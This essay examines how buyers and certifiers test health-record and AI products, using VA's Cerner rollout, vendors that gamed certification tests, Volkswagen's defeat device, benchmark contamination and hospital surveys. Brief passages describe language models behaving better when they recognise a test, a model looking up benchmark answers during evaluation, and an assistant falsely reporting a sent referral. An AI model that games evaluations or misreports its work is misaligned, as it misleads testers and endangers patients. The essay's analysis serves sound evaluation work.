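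VA signed the contract in May 2018, for up to $10 billion over ten years, without inviting competing bids. It estimated that the whole project would cost $16 billion. At a 2022 hearing, printed as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *VA's Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2023), the chairman said VA had been irresponsible not to get an independent estimate first. VA received one in 2022, for $49.8 billion, including 15 years of running costs.

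VA and Cerner shared a test plan that graded each fault. Both "critical" and "high" faults could make the system fail, but high ones had an acceptable workaround. Open critical faults peaked at 101 in January 2020, and open high faults peaked at 532 in June.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the list of faults in late September 2020, about a month before the first hospital switched over. According to GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2021), 17 critical and 361 high-severity faults were still open, although the test plan required VA to resolve them before the switch. GAO advised VA to wait until it had closed the critical faults and either closed the high-severity ones or found workarounds that users accepted.

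The Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington, started using the system on 24 October. By then VA had closed all 17 critical faults and 306 of those rated high. Of the remaining 55, users had accepted workarounds for 47, seven concerned features meant for later sites, and VA had a solution for the last. GAO agreed that VA had followed its advice. On paper, the acceptance test succeeded. It exposed hundreds of serious faults, and the buyer had nearly all of them dealt with before the centre started using the system.

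In February 2021 GAO recommended the same rule for every later site. VA agreed "in principle" but, as Becker's Hospital Review reported, said it did not plan to stop the launch. VA wrote in its formal reply to GAO, dated 25 January, that Spokane had started with "no patient safety issues", although Cerner's support staff had found more than 2,000 lost medical orders there three months earlier.

### The unknown queue

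Almost everything a hospital does for a patient, from an X-ray to a follow-up visit, starts with a clinician's order. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, explains how orders went missing:

1. A doctor entered an order and picked a destination, such as a particular clinic, from a drop-down list.
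2. The software could deliver the order only if Cerner had matched that destination to that type of order. The list also showed destinations that Cerner had not matched.
3. If the doctor picked an unmatched destination, the system accepted the order and let the doctor sign it. No alert appeared, and the order looked as though it had gone through.
4. The order went to a list known as the "unknown queue", and the clinic received nothing.
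5. Hospital staff could not see the queue. A Cerner employee had to send them a daily report, and they then cancelled each order and entered it again.

VistA had handled the same mistake better, because it warned the doctor and would not accept the signature.

Four days after the start, a radiology technician reported missing orders because patients were asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's staff found the other 2,000 the next day. By June 2021, the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

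VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 cases and found 149 in which the delay had harmed a patient. They classed 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, and the order went into the queue. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and a hospital admitted him. Some of the harms classed as minor look more serious than that. One patient in that group waited 14 months for help with uncontrolled diabetes, and shortly before he got it, a doctor found that diabetes had damaged his kidneys.

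The repair was slow. Cerner removed the unmatched destinations in September 2021, eleven months after the technician's report, and added an alert the following February. VA could not list the contents of the queue for itself until March 2022. On 23 June 2022 the head of the project told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average. They had checked that morning and found 522 at six medical centres. (A later VA letter gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone, which probably explains much of the difference.)

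### The dispute over who knew

The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA information about the queue that it could act on before the system went live. Customers had described trouble with the queue on Cerner's user forum as early as 2014, and a Cerner leader told the inspectors that every client had the queue and had to monitor it. After the inspectors sent VA a draft of their report, Cerner produced a document asserting that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor said they had not heard of the queue before the system went live, and the project's managers could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval.

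Donald Remy, then VA's deputy secretary, accepted the inspectors' two recommendations but disputed much of the report. He argued that the queue was a deliberate safety net for orders the system couldn't deliver, most of which resulted from human error. He said minutes and a workshop from 2020 showed that VA and Cerner had discussed the queue. He also thought the count should exclude the radiology orders, because they came from walk-in patients and were not really unfilled. He accepted the other 2,512 and blamed them on six weeks in which staff had not checked the queue and Cerner had not reminded them to.

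The inspectors replied that staff had to deal with every radiology order too. They also rejected human error as an explanation because the software had offered doctors the wrong destinations and then accepted them.

Remy had a point about the design. Software needs somewhere to put orders that it can't deliver, and the inspectors agreed that the queue worked as Cerner intended. Remy reported that hospital leaders who had learned to use it wanted to keep it. But the queue protects patients only if somebody reads it, and his account of the minutes makes VA look worse, because if the department knew about the queue in January 2020, it had nine months to test it and assign someone to check it.

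One recommendation was that Remy review why Cerner had not informed VA. VA OIG closed the recommendation in September 2022 as not implemented.

### Whether a better test would have found the fault

A tester who entered orders with unmatched destinations and checked whether they arrived would almost certainly have found the fault. Unlike a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, this one should have shown up with a single such order, because the system was designed to send them to the queue. Even a tester who didn't suspect the fault would have had a good chance of finding it. If one in ten of the listed destinations was unmatched, 30 orders to randomly chosen destinations would have had a 96% chance of including at least one unmatched destination.

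The tester would have had to follow each order to the clinic, because the doctor's screen showed nothing wrong. The test would also have had to use the hospital's own list of destinations, with the queue switched on. The queue is optional, and the version for federal agencies did not use it until May 2020, so earlier tests could not have shown orders going into it.

This is easier to see in hindsight, because people who write tests from a list of requirements tend to check that valid orders arrive and may not think to enter invalid ones. But entering invalid data is an ordinary testing technique. VA OIG's *Documentation Deficiencies for Electronic Health Record Interface Testing* (2025) illustrates VA's testing with a tester who enters a made-up patient and checks that the system returns "person not found". VA also had VistA as a good standard of comparison. Entering the same faulty orders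 in both systems would have shown that only one rejected them.

Finding the fault probably wouldn't have delayed the start. Staff could re-enter orders from Cerner's daily report, which counts as a workaround, so VA could have graded the fault "high" and deferred it along with the other 47. Finding it would still have helped patients a great deal, because someone would have been reading the queue from the first day.

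### The halt and North Chicago

VA paused new installations in 2021 to review the project, then installed the system at four more sites between March and June 2022. That September, its under secretary for health told senators about a visit to Columbus, Ohio, one of the four sites, where many clinicians were not confident that their orders were reaching the right place. At the same hearing, two months after his letter to the inspectors, Remy said the system was "not even close" to delivering for veterans as it should.

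In April 2023 VA halted the installations. One reason, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026), was 360 outages and other major incidents at the first five sites. VA had originally planned an independent assessment of how well the system worked in real use, which might have helped, but GAO found that VA had not carried one out by January 2023.

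The Spokesman-Review reported that VA had linked the system to more than 4,400 cases of harm, from minor to catastrophic, including six deaths. VistA must have contributed to some harm too, so this figure doesn't measure how much harm the change of system added. Remy had asked for a comparison of undelivered orders in the two systems. The inspectors reasonably refused because VistA never sent signed orders to a queue, but a comparison of the two record systems as a whole would have been useful.

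The halt was only a partial refusal. The five sites kept the system, and in March 2024 VA installed it at a sixth, a North Chicago hospital it runs with the Department of Defense. By March 2025 VA had committed $13.84 billion to the project, including $5.85 billion for the vendor's contract.

At North Chicago, the record system had 100 interfaces, which are connections to other equipment and software such as X-ray machines. The 2025 memorandum covers a sample of 24. VA and Oracle had run the right tests on all 24 but documented some of them poorly. For four interfaces, staff had recorded 17 tests as "passed" while marking all 177 of their steps as "no run". VA's testing director said that VA's testers had watched another team do the work. That may well be true, but only three of the 17 tests had any supporting documents, so nobody can confirm it from the records.

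Another interface, to VA's payment system, went into use untested because a cyberattack had shut down a company it depended on. VA did not finish checking it until January 2025. The most familiar problem was that military doctors at the hospital would be unable to order items such as crutches from VA, which staff realised only three months before the start. Nobody had written a test for this, and with the start approaching, VA settled for a manual workaround.

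### The 2026 restart

VA resumed deployment in 2026, starting with four medical centres in Michigan. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony from 18 November 2026, reports 13 new sites in six months, compared with six between October 2020 and March 2024. VA plans 26 more in 2027.

GAO verified in July that nine sites after Spokane had started with no critical or high faults from testing still open, and it closed its 2021 recommendations. But starting without such faults did not reliably predict how well the system would work in 2022. GAO had reported in 2025 that the sites after Spokane started without them, and those included the four 2022 sites, where users' complaints about safety and reliability helped halt the project.

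There is less evidence from actual use. VA officials told GAO that the Michigan centres were generally meeting their performance targets, but a survey of users was not yet complete. Harris found that, as of August, VA still had no plans for the independent assessment it had dropped years before. By November, VA had not completed 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations. FedScoop reported that a congressman had also asked when VA would deal with recommendations from its own inspectors, some dating from 2022.

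A former Oracle employee alleges that the company laid her off for warning supervisors that inadequate training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). So far this is one person's account, but if she is right, people at the vendor knew of hazards that may have been missing from VA's list of faults.

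Oracle does not seem to have lost much of VA's business over the trouble. In 2022 an Oracle executive told senators that the company could finish the agreed work without more money. Will (2026) reported in *Here’s how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* that the same executive was due back in Congress in November 2026 to face lawmakers angry about a $17 billion increase. The contract's ceiling is now $27 billion, according to Oliverio (2026) in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B*. Auditors are still waiting for the records behind VA's estimate of $56.5 billion for the project.

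### Which failures would recur with an AI model

One purchase can't show how often buyers fail in these ways, and this one is well known partly because it went wrong. The Department of Defense finished installing the same product in March 2024, so some of the trouble probably came from VA's own settings, training and management. Other hospitals had the same queue, but most don't have an inspector general, so there is no comparable record of what happened to their patients.

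Buyers could easily fail to detect a similar fault in an AI product. An AI assistant that books appointments might tell a doctor that it has sent a referral when it hasn't. The remedy is again to compare what the assistant reports with what the clinic receives, but this would take far more testing. Cerner's unknown queue captured every mismatched order, so a few deliberately mismatched orders would have exposed the fault. An AI model might lose one referral in 500 and handle the same request correctly the next time, so the buyer would need to test hundreds or thousands of cases, and might have to repeat them after every update.

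VA was not told about the queue, but it could probably have learned about it by asking another Cerner customer what its staff had to check each day. Buyers of AI products can ask the same question. In one way they are better off than VA was, because leading developers publish long safety documents and outsiders often report a new model's faults within days. However, those documents and reports cover only the model. VA's problem arose from the interaction between the product and one hospital's list of clinics, and an AI developer would not know about a similar fault unless the vendor or the hospital reported it.

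How often other buyers would fail to refuse a system, as VA did, depends on what they have bought. VA had reasons to keep its new system. It had already abandoned three attempts to modernise VistA, it wanted the same system as the military, and it had spent billions. The project's managers also came to defend the product. In December 2021, VA staff sent the project's executive director details of harm the system had done to patients. Four months later, the director told Congress there was no evidence of any such harm. A hospital that rents a separate note-writing assistant can cancel it far more easily, but if the assistant is part of the hospital's record system, the hospital may be in much the same position as VA.

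## Certification as a substitute for the buyer's own test

A clinic with three doctors can't test a product the way Veterans Affairs did, because it has nobody to write a test plan and no inspectors to find out later what the plan missed. But it can buy a product that somebody else has already tested. Certification spreads the cost of one test over every customer, and no clinic has to wait for another to volunteer to run the test.

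American health record software is a useful case for judging how well certification can replace a buyer's own test. Certifiers have tested this software for about 15 years, and the government has taken action against several vendors over how they passed.

### How a health record earns its certificate

In 2009 Congress set out to move doctors and hospitals from paper to electronic records, and it tied the money to certified products. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed in 2017 against a vendor called eClinicalWorks, describes the steps:

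1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, publishes the criteria. One of them is that the software can send prescriptions electronically using standard drug codes.
2. The vendor declares to a certification body, which ONC has authorised, that its product meets the criteria.
3. An accredited laboratory tests the product with standard scripts that list every step the vendor must carry out. Vendors can read the scripts before the test.
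4. If the product passes, the certification body certifies it. The vendor must then keep it working accurately, reliably and safely in doctors' offices, and cooperate with later checks.
5. Doctors who want the federal payments declare each year that they use a certified product and meet certain targets for using it.

A doctor could receive up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, for using certified records. Since 2015 Medicare has also cut the fees of doctors who don't use them, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. Certification is legally voluntary, as ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

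A doctor needed the certificate both as evidence that the software worked and as a condition of getting paid. The doctor got paid whether or not the evidence was any good, and so had little financial reason to check it.

### Sixteen drug codes

RxNorm is a standard vocabulary that gives each drug, in each form and dose, its own code, so that a pharmacy's computer can identify exactly what the doctor prescribed. To earn the certificate, a product had to send these codes with its prescriptions.

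According to the government's complaint, eClinicalWorks read the test scripts, which called for 16 particular drugs, and typed the RxNorm codes for those drugs into the software it brought to the test. It did not build the function to look up any other code. The product passed, and the certification body certified it in July 2013. The body retested the product in May 2015 with the same script and the same 16 drugs, and the product passed again. In December 2016, after learning of the investigation, the company told the health department that it had not sent RxNorm codes before that August. By then, 39,480 doctors and other providers had told the government that they were using a certified product.

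A tester could have exposed this by trying one code at random. If the vocabulary had 20,000 codes, the chance of picking one that the company had not typed in would have been 99.9%. A customer could also have found the fault by checking what the pharmacy received. The doctor's screen would not have shown it, just as VA's doctors saw no sign that their orders had been lost.

The complaint lists other faults that were arguably more dangerous. When a doctor adjusted a drug's strength to suit a patient, the software could stop checking for interactions with other drugs. It sometimes displayed several patients' information at once. These faults appeared only in particular situations, so a test script with fixed cases was unlikely to find them.

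In spring 2015 the certification body did conclude that the product broke a rule requiring software to export all of a customer's patient records in one go. An eClinicalWorks employee had written internally that he didn't think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data". The rule directly affects a buyer's ability to refuse, because a clinic that can't take its records with it can hardly leave. A clinic's own test could show that the export was missing, but a single clinic could not make the vendor build one.

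The government also alleged that eClinicalWorks paid customers to recommend it. A customer could earn up to $250 for speaking to a prospective buyer as a reference, and more if the buyer signed. The company's lists marked customers who wouldn't speak well of the product as "not referenceable". Asking an existing customer about a product's known problems is still worthwhile, but the buyer should find that customer without the vendor's help.

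In May 2017 the company and some of its staff agreed to pay $155 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* notes that the claims were only allegations and that nobody determined liability. Ropes & Gray thought the list of software faults read more like "hyper-technical critiques" of a very complex program than like a description of fraud. That view is reasonable for some of the faults, since all large programs have bugs, but not for the 16 codes, which the company must have entered deliberately to pass the test if the government's account is right.

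### Who found the faults

The case began with a whistleblower, Brendan Delaney. The Justice Department's release identifies him as a software technician who had formerly worked for a New York City agency, the Division of Health Care Access and Improvement. The release does not mention where he found the faults. His lawyers, Phillips & Cohen (2017), wrote that he first became aware of them while working for the city, a buyer of the software, when he was installing it for prisoners' health care at Rikers Island.

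However, he can't have seen the hard-coding there, because he left the city's employment in 2011 and the company didn't take the test until 2013. At Rikers he saw the software fail in ordinary use, with errors in drug records and one patient's information in another's file. He later worked as a consultant on hospital record systems, and he filed his lawsuit in 2015.

The buyer apparently did nothing with what Delaney found. Becker's Hospital Review's *New CBS docuseries highlights eClinicalWorks whistleblower* reports him saying that his managers pushed his concerns aside and that upper management then ignored him. Siwicki's *eClinicalWorks whistleblower* quotes his complaint about the "indifference" of senior city health officials. This is Delaney's account, but it resembles the VA case, where managers carried on despite what staff knew.

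The vendor finally changed because a law let Delaney sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, about $30 million. The settlement required eClinicalWorks to pay for outside reviews of its software quality for five years, tell customers promptly about safety problems, and transfer departing customers' data to competitors without charge.

### Other vendors, and certifiers who missed the paperwork

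Two later settlements involved similar conduct. Greenway Health agreed in 2019 to pay $57.25 million. The government alleged that Greenway had modified the software it used in the test so that the certifier would believe the product could handle the required clinical vocabulary. NextGen Healthcare agreed in 2023 to pay $31 million over allegations that it passed by using an additional program built only to run the test scripts. The whistleblowers in that case were two health care workers at South Dakota's prison department, which used NextGen's software. Neither settlement included a finding of liability.

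Vendors could also get certified without cheating, because certifiers did not always enforce their own rules. The criteria required vendors to design their products around users' needs and to report how they had tested this. In 2015 a MedStar Health team led by Raj Ratwani reviewed the reports of the vendors with the most customers. The team began with 50 vendors, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Large Number of EHRs Do Not Meet Usability Standards*. Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards* reported that about a third of those it analysed had no such design process or had not declared one. About 63% had tested their products on fewer than the recommended 15 users, and 17% had tested systems meant for physicians without any physicians.

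The user numbers fell short of a recommendation, so a certifier could fairly let them pass. The missing design process was a requirement, and the certifiers had the reports in front of them. McCann, in *Many ONC-certified EHRs actually fail to meet certification standards*, drew the obvious lesson for customers, that a certified product may not meet the requirements printed on the certificate. (The hospitals whose software missed dangerous orders in Leapfrog's test were mostly using certified products too.)

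### Cars that recognised the test, and aircraft with a function nobody mentioned

A secret test script would have stopped eClinicalWorks but not Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected when they were being tested. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. The software monitored signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the pattern of a laboratory test, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

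Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted installing the software in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

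A driver who refused to buy a Volkswagen would have deprived the company of one sale, while the regulators could bar a whole year's diesel models from the American market. A certifier willing to use that power can influence a developer far more by refusing an AI model than any hospital can. But the regulators didn't know they had a reason to refuse the cars until somebody tested them in real use.

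A language model that behaves better when it recognises a test can mislead the tester, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests, though usually nobody has programmed the model to do so. For a buyer, the equivalent of a road test is a pilot in real work.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows a different gap. The aircraft had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor, and false readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

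Before the first crash, most airlines and their pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration group that decides what training pilots need. That group left MCAS out of its report, so it was also missing from American airlines' manuals and training materials. Airlines fly new aircraft before accepting them, but a normal flight with a working sensor would have shown nothing. To test MCAS properly, an airline would have had to know about it and feed it a false sensor reading.

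The customers' buying power made things worse. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their pilots could fly without expensive new training. House committee investigators found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator sessions. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to play down anything that might make those sessions necessary.

A hospital could be in the airlines' position if a vendor gives its note-writing assistant a new ability, such as placing orders, without disclosing it. The assistant would still pass the hospital's old test, because none of the test cases would cover the new function. A certifier can help only if the vendor is required to disclose such changes and does so truthfully.

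### Public benchmarks and leaked answers

AI has no widely used certificate for how a model behaves. Buyers often look instead at public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that developers run on their models. Benchmarks have the same weakness as the drug codes, because everyone can read the questions beforehand.

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability even if the developer hasn't cheated. Models learn from huge amounts of internet text, some of which contains benchmark questions posted with their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and a model trained on such text may partly remember the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model would get 70% of them right without having seen any. If it has memorised the answers to 300, it gets those right along with 70% of the other 700, and scores 79%. It would then rank above an uncontaminated model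 that scores 75%.

One way to measure the effect of contamination is to write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores. Researchers at the data company Scale AI did this in 2024 for a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new questions, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets. This suggests that contamination raises some models' scores but doesn't account for everything models achieve on benchmarks. Newer models can also look up answers during a test if they have internet access, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

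Developers can also submit a different model from the one they release. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it cited a high position on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The model that placed second was an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the site tested the version that people could download, it came about 32nd. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, so this was very different from the fraud alleged against NextGen, but a buyer who relied on the ranking would have been misled about the product in much the same way.

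Keeping the test questions secret helps, and so does changing them each time, as Leapfrog does with its imaginary patients. But unless the buyer runs the AI model on its own machines, it has to send the questions to the vendor's or developer's servers, so they are fully secret only the first time. A buyer that wants to reuse its hidden test set should make sure its contract forbids the vendor and the developer from training on its data, and should replace some of the cases before each retest. It should also test through an ordinary account, since a vendor could connect a special trial account to a better model.

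### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The certificate that AI vendors are most likely to show a buyer covers the company's management of AI. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, decide what to do about them, keep records, review the results and correct problems.

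An outside auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The auditor doesn't measure how often the vendor's model invents an allergy, and the standard sets no maximum rate. A company can meet the standard by setting its own limits and following its own procedure when a product exceeds them. The certificate also has a stated scope, which may leave out the product on offer, so a buyer should check the scope first.

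Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Later that year, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The faults did not breach the standard, which doesn't guarantee that nothing will go wrong. A hospital that had taken the certificate as evidence about the quality of its notes would have misread it.

A better argument for such certificates is that an auditor can at least ask for the vendor's internal records. A hospital can test the assistant's notes, but it can't see whether the vendor has a routine for recording customers' complaints or for warning other customers about a known hazard. VA's problem with the unknown queue was partly a failure of this kind. The settlement with eClinicalWorks took the same approach by requiring an outside organisation to assess the company's software quality controls and report twice a year. But those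 reviewers answered to a government agency that had just made the company pay $155 million, whereas an ordinary ISO auditor is paid by the company it audits.

### The American label for medical AI

A certifier can also require vendors to disclose facts, leaving the judgement to the buyer. American health record rules have required such disclosure for AI since January 2025, and will stop on 28 December 2026.

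The rule covers predictive tools, such as Epic's sepsis model, when they come with certified software. The vendor has to make 31 facts available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how well it performed in validation. Vendors also have to manage the tool's risks, but the rule sets no minimum accuracy. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels. The comparison is apt, because nutrition labels also describe a product without setting a minimum standard for its quality.

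In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and the whole AI label. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 removed only 14 criteria, revised seven and kept the minimum requirements for usability and quality management. But the rule did remove the whole AI label, as well as the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

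ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that complying with the rule discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was other regulators' responsibility. The first is probably true but mostly irrelevant, because the committee that decides whether to buy a tool might read about its training data even if a doctor on a night shift won't. Nonalgorithmic notes that some public comments made this argument. Most commenters opposed removing the label. Relying on other regulators leaves a gap, because many of the tools inside health records fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices.

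A label also has limits, as Medicare's trial of AI in approving treatments shows. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests and human review raised that to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. Nonalgorithmic points out that a label would show who paid for such a tool, which matters when its vendors earn part of their fee from savings on denials. But the label would not have shown how often reviewers overruled the software, because nobody knew that until people used the software.

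Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts. DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, a free template from a Duke University institute, covers the full list. A large hospital group will probably get its answers, but a small clinic may find that the vendor no longer has to reply. European law, by contrast, requires some disclosures from AI providers directly.

### The case for certification

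Certification is easiest to defend as a minimum. A three-doctor clinic can't check whether a product keeps a reliable log of who changed a record, and without a rule some vendors might not build one. Certification criteria exclude products that lack basic features. This is like removing the worst cars from Akerlof's used-car market, which raises the average quality of those left and makes it safer to buy without an inspection.

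Sharing the cost also allows a much larger test. Checking 3,000 draft notes at $100 each would cost $300,000, which a single clinic could not afford, but a thousand clinics splitting the bill would pay $300 each. If none of the notes contained an invented allergy, the true rate of such errors would probably be below one in 1,000 notes, at least for that version of the model on the certifier's recordings. Each clinic would still have to check its own settings.

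Every vendor faces the same test, so a buyer can compare their products. Most of this advantage is lost if the certifier reports only a pass, because an excellent product and a barely adequate one get the same certificate. If the certifier published each product's failure rates, a careful vendor could charge more for a better product.

Perhaps the strongest argument for certification is legal. A small customer can't change an AI developer's standard disclaimers, but a vendor seeking a certificate must sign a declaration about what its product does. If the declaration is false, the vendor can be liable for far more than a year's fees. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses.

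That threat depended on federal money, however. The government could sue eClinicalWorks because false declarations had led it to pay doctors who didn't qualify. A private firm that relies on a false certificate would have to bring its own case under ordinary contract or fraud law. And if the certification criteria are weak, a vendor can truthfully say its product meets them even if the product harms patients.

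A buyer can get part of the benefit of certification by writing the vendor's claims into the contract. If a vendor advertises fewer than one invented allergy per 1,000 clinical notes, a hospital can ask it to warrant that figure for the version the hospital will use, and to repeat the warranty whenever the model changes. If the vendor refuses, the hospital has a good reason to run its own test before paying.

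## Surveys and interviews on who tests

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they have tested at least some of it on their own data. Predictive AI is software, such as Epic's sepsis model, that estimates how likely something is to happen. These answers come from a yearly questionnaire on information technology that the American Hospital Association (AHA) sends to hospitals' chief executives, who are supposed to pass it to whoever knows most about the subject, usually the chief information officer.

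### An increase that was mostly a change of measure

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 questionnaire. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy and 44% had checked for bias, meaning whether a model works less well for some groups of patients (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief, reports higher figures for 2024. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% had checked accuracy, 74% had checked for bias and 79% had checked the models after installation.

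The apparent rise in testing for bias from 44% to 74% in a year seems to come from a difference in how hospitals were counted. The AHA asked each hospital whether it had tested all, most, some, few or none of its models, with "don't know" as another option. The 74% includes hospitals that had tested only a few. When Chang and colleagues counted only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, their figures for 2023 almost matched Nong's, so she seems to have used this stricter measure.

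| Check on the hospital's own data | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| After installation | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that test anything barely changed, but more hospitals tested most of what they use. That is still an improvement if the two years' answers are comparable. Only 58% of hospitals replied in 2023 and 51% in 2024, and they weren't all the same hospitals. The researchers gave more weight to types of hospital that seldom reply, but this can't correct for any hospitals that didn't reply because they had nothing good to report.

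*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which also used the 2024 answers, reports that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models ran all three checks on most or all of them. Another 32.6% ran none of the checks on most or all of their models, though some of these hospitals had tested a few.

### Which hospitals test least

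Testing varied most between hospitals in larger groups and independent ones. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in groups had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, compared with 41% of independent ones. The gap had widened since 2023, when the figures were 66% and 44%. The difference by size was smaller (65% of small hospitals and 74% of large ones). Customers of the leading health record vendor reported more testing than other vendors' customers (80% against 52%).

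The questionnaire didn't ask hospitals why they didn't test. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons that Nong's team suggested: hospitals may lack the money or technical staff, underestimate the harm, have no financial incentive, or believe that nobody requires a test.

Most hospitals that use predictive AI without reporting that they have checked the accuracy of most of it belong to hospital groups. Independent hospitals are much less likely to use predictive AI at all (37%, against 86% of hospitals in groups). About 22% of independent hospitals use it without reporting such checks, compared with about 21% of hospitals in groups, but there are more than twice as many hospitals in groups.

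### What a "yes" can mean

The survey is good evidence that many hospitals consider testing part of their job, but much weaker evidence that their tests would find a serious fault. A hospital that compared the sepsis model's scores with the records of 20 patients could give the same survey answer as the Michigan researchers, who used about 38,500 hospital stays. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, those 20 patients would include one or two with sepsis, far too few to show that the model misses two thirds of sepsis cases.

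The wording also lets a hospital count a test that its head office ran elsewhere in the group, because the AHA asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system". This may explain part of the apparent advantage of hospitals in groups. Where the test was run matters because, in Leapfrog's prescribing test, hospitals in the same group using the same products had widely different scores.

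The survey also doesn't separate models that hospitals bought from models they built. Half of the hospitals with predictive AI use some models they developed themselves, and Nong found that hospitals with their own models were more likely to test. A hospital that reports testing "some" of its models may have tested only its own, so the figures probably overstate how often hospitals test what they buy.

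In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had checked accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had checked for bias. Some of these hospitals may have had a department that ran good tests without the chief information officer knowing, but the hospital is unlikely to have used those results to decide on a purchase.

The AHA asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluation, and 74% named more than one person or body. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where several layers of staff check each other's work. It could equally mean that each committee expects another to do the checking, and the survey can't show which of them can stop a purchase. The AHA also didn't ask what the tests found, whether the hospital had set a pass mark, or whether it had ever rejected a product.

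### Generative AI spread before anyone counted the tests

Generative AI, which can draft notes and messages, spread quickly through hospitals. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals used it within their health record software and another 24.7% planned to within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) puts use in 2025 at 77%, but that includes tools outside the record software. The figure comparable to the 2024 one is 61%, nearly double the 2024 rate and slightly above what hospitals had planned. By 2025, 73% of hospitals used AI to draft notes from recordings of consultations.

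Everson and colleagues found that the hospitals that test most had not adopted generative AI first. In 2024, 61% of hospitals that ran one of the three checks on most of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 40% of those that ran all three. Another 40% of the hospitals that ran all three planned to start within a year. Among hospitals that were using generative AI or about to, those that ran all three checks were still 12 percentage points less likely to have started, after the researchers adjusted for size, ownership, vendor and other differences.

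Careful buyers may be waiting for better evidence, in which case testing affects purchases only by delaying them. But the survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show that testing caused the delay. Adoption differed more by health record vendor, with 49% of Epic's customers using generative AI compared with 16% of Oracle's. Everson and colleagues concluded that adoption may depend more on what a hospital's vendor offers, and on money, than on whether the hospital can evaluate the product.

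These checks were all on predictive models. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a separate question on generative AI, with the same three checks, but Richwine and colleagues give no figures for how many hospitals test their generative tools. The survey's examples of accuracy for predictive models are two standard statistical measures, while its example for generative AI is the "usefulness of generated text". A hospital could therefore answer yes after asking its doctors whether they liked the drafts, even if the doctors had missed errors such as an invented allergy.

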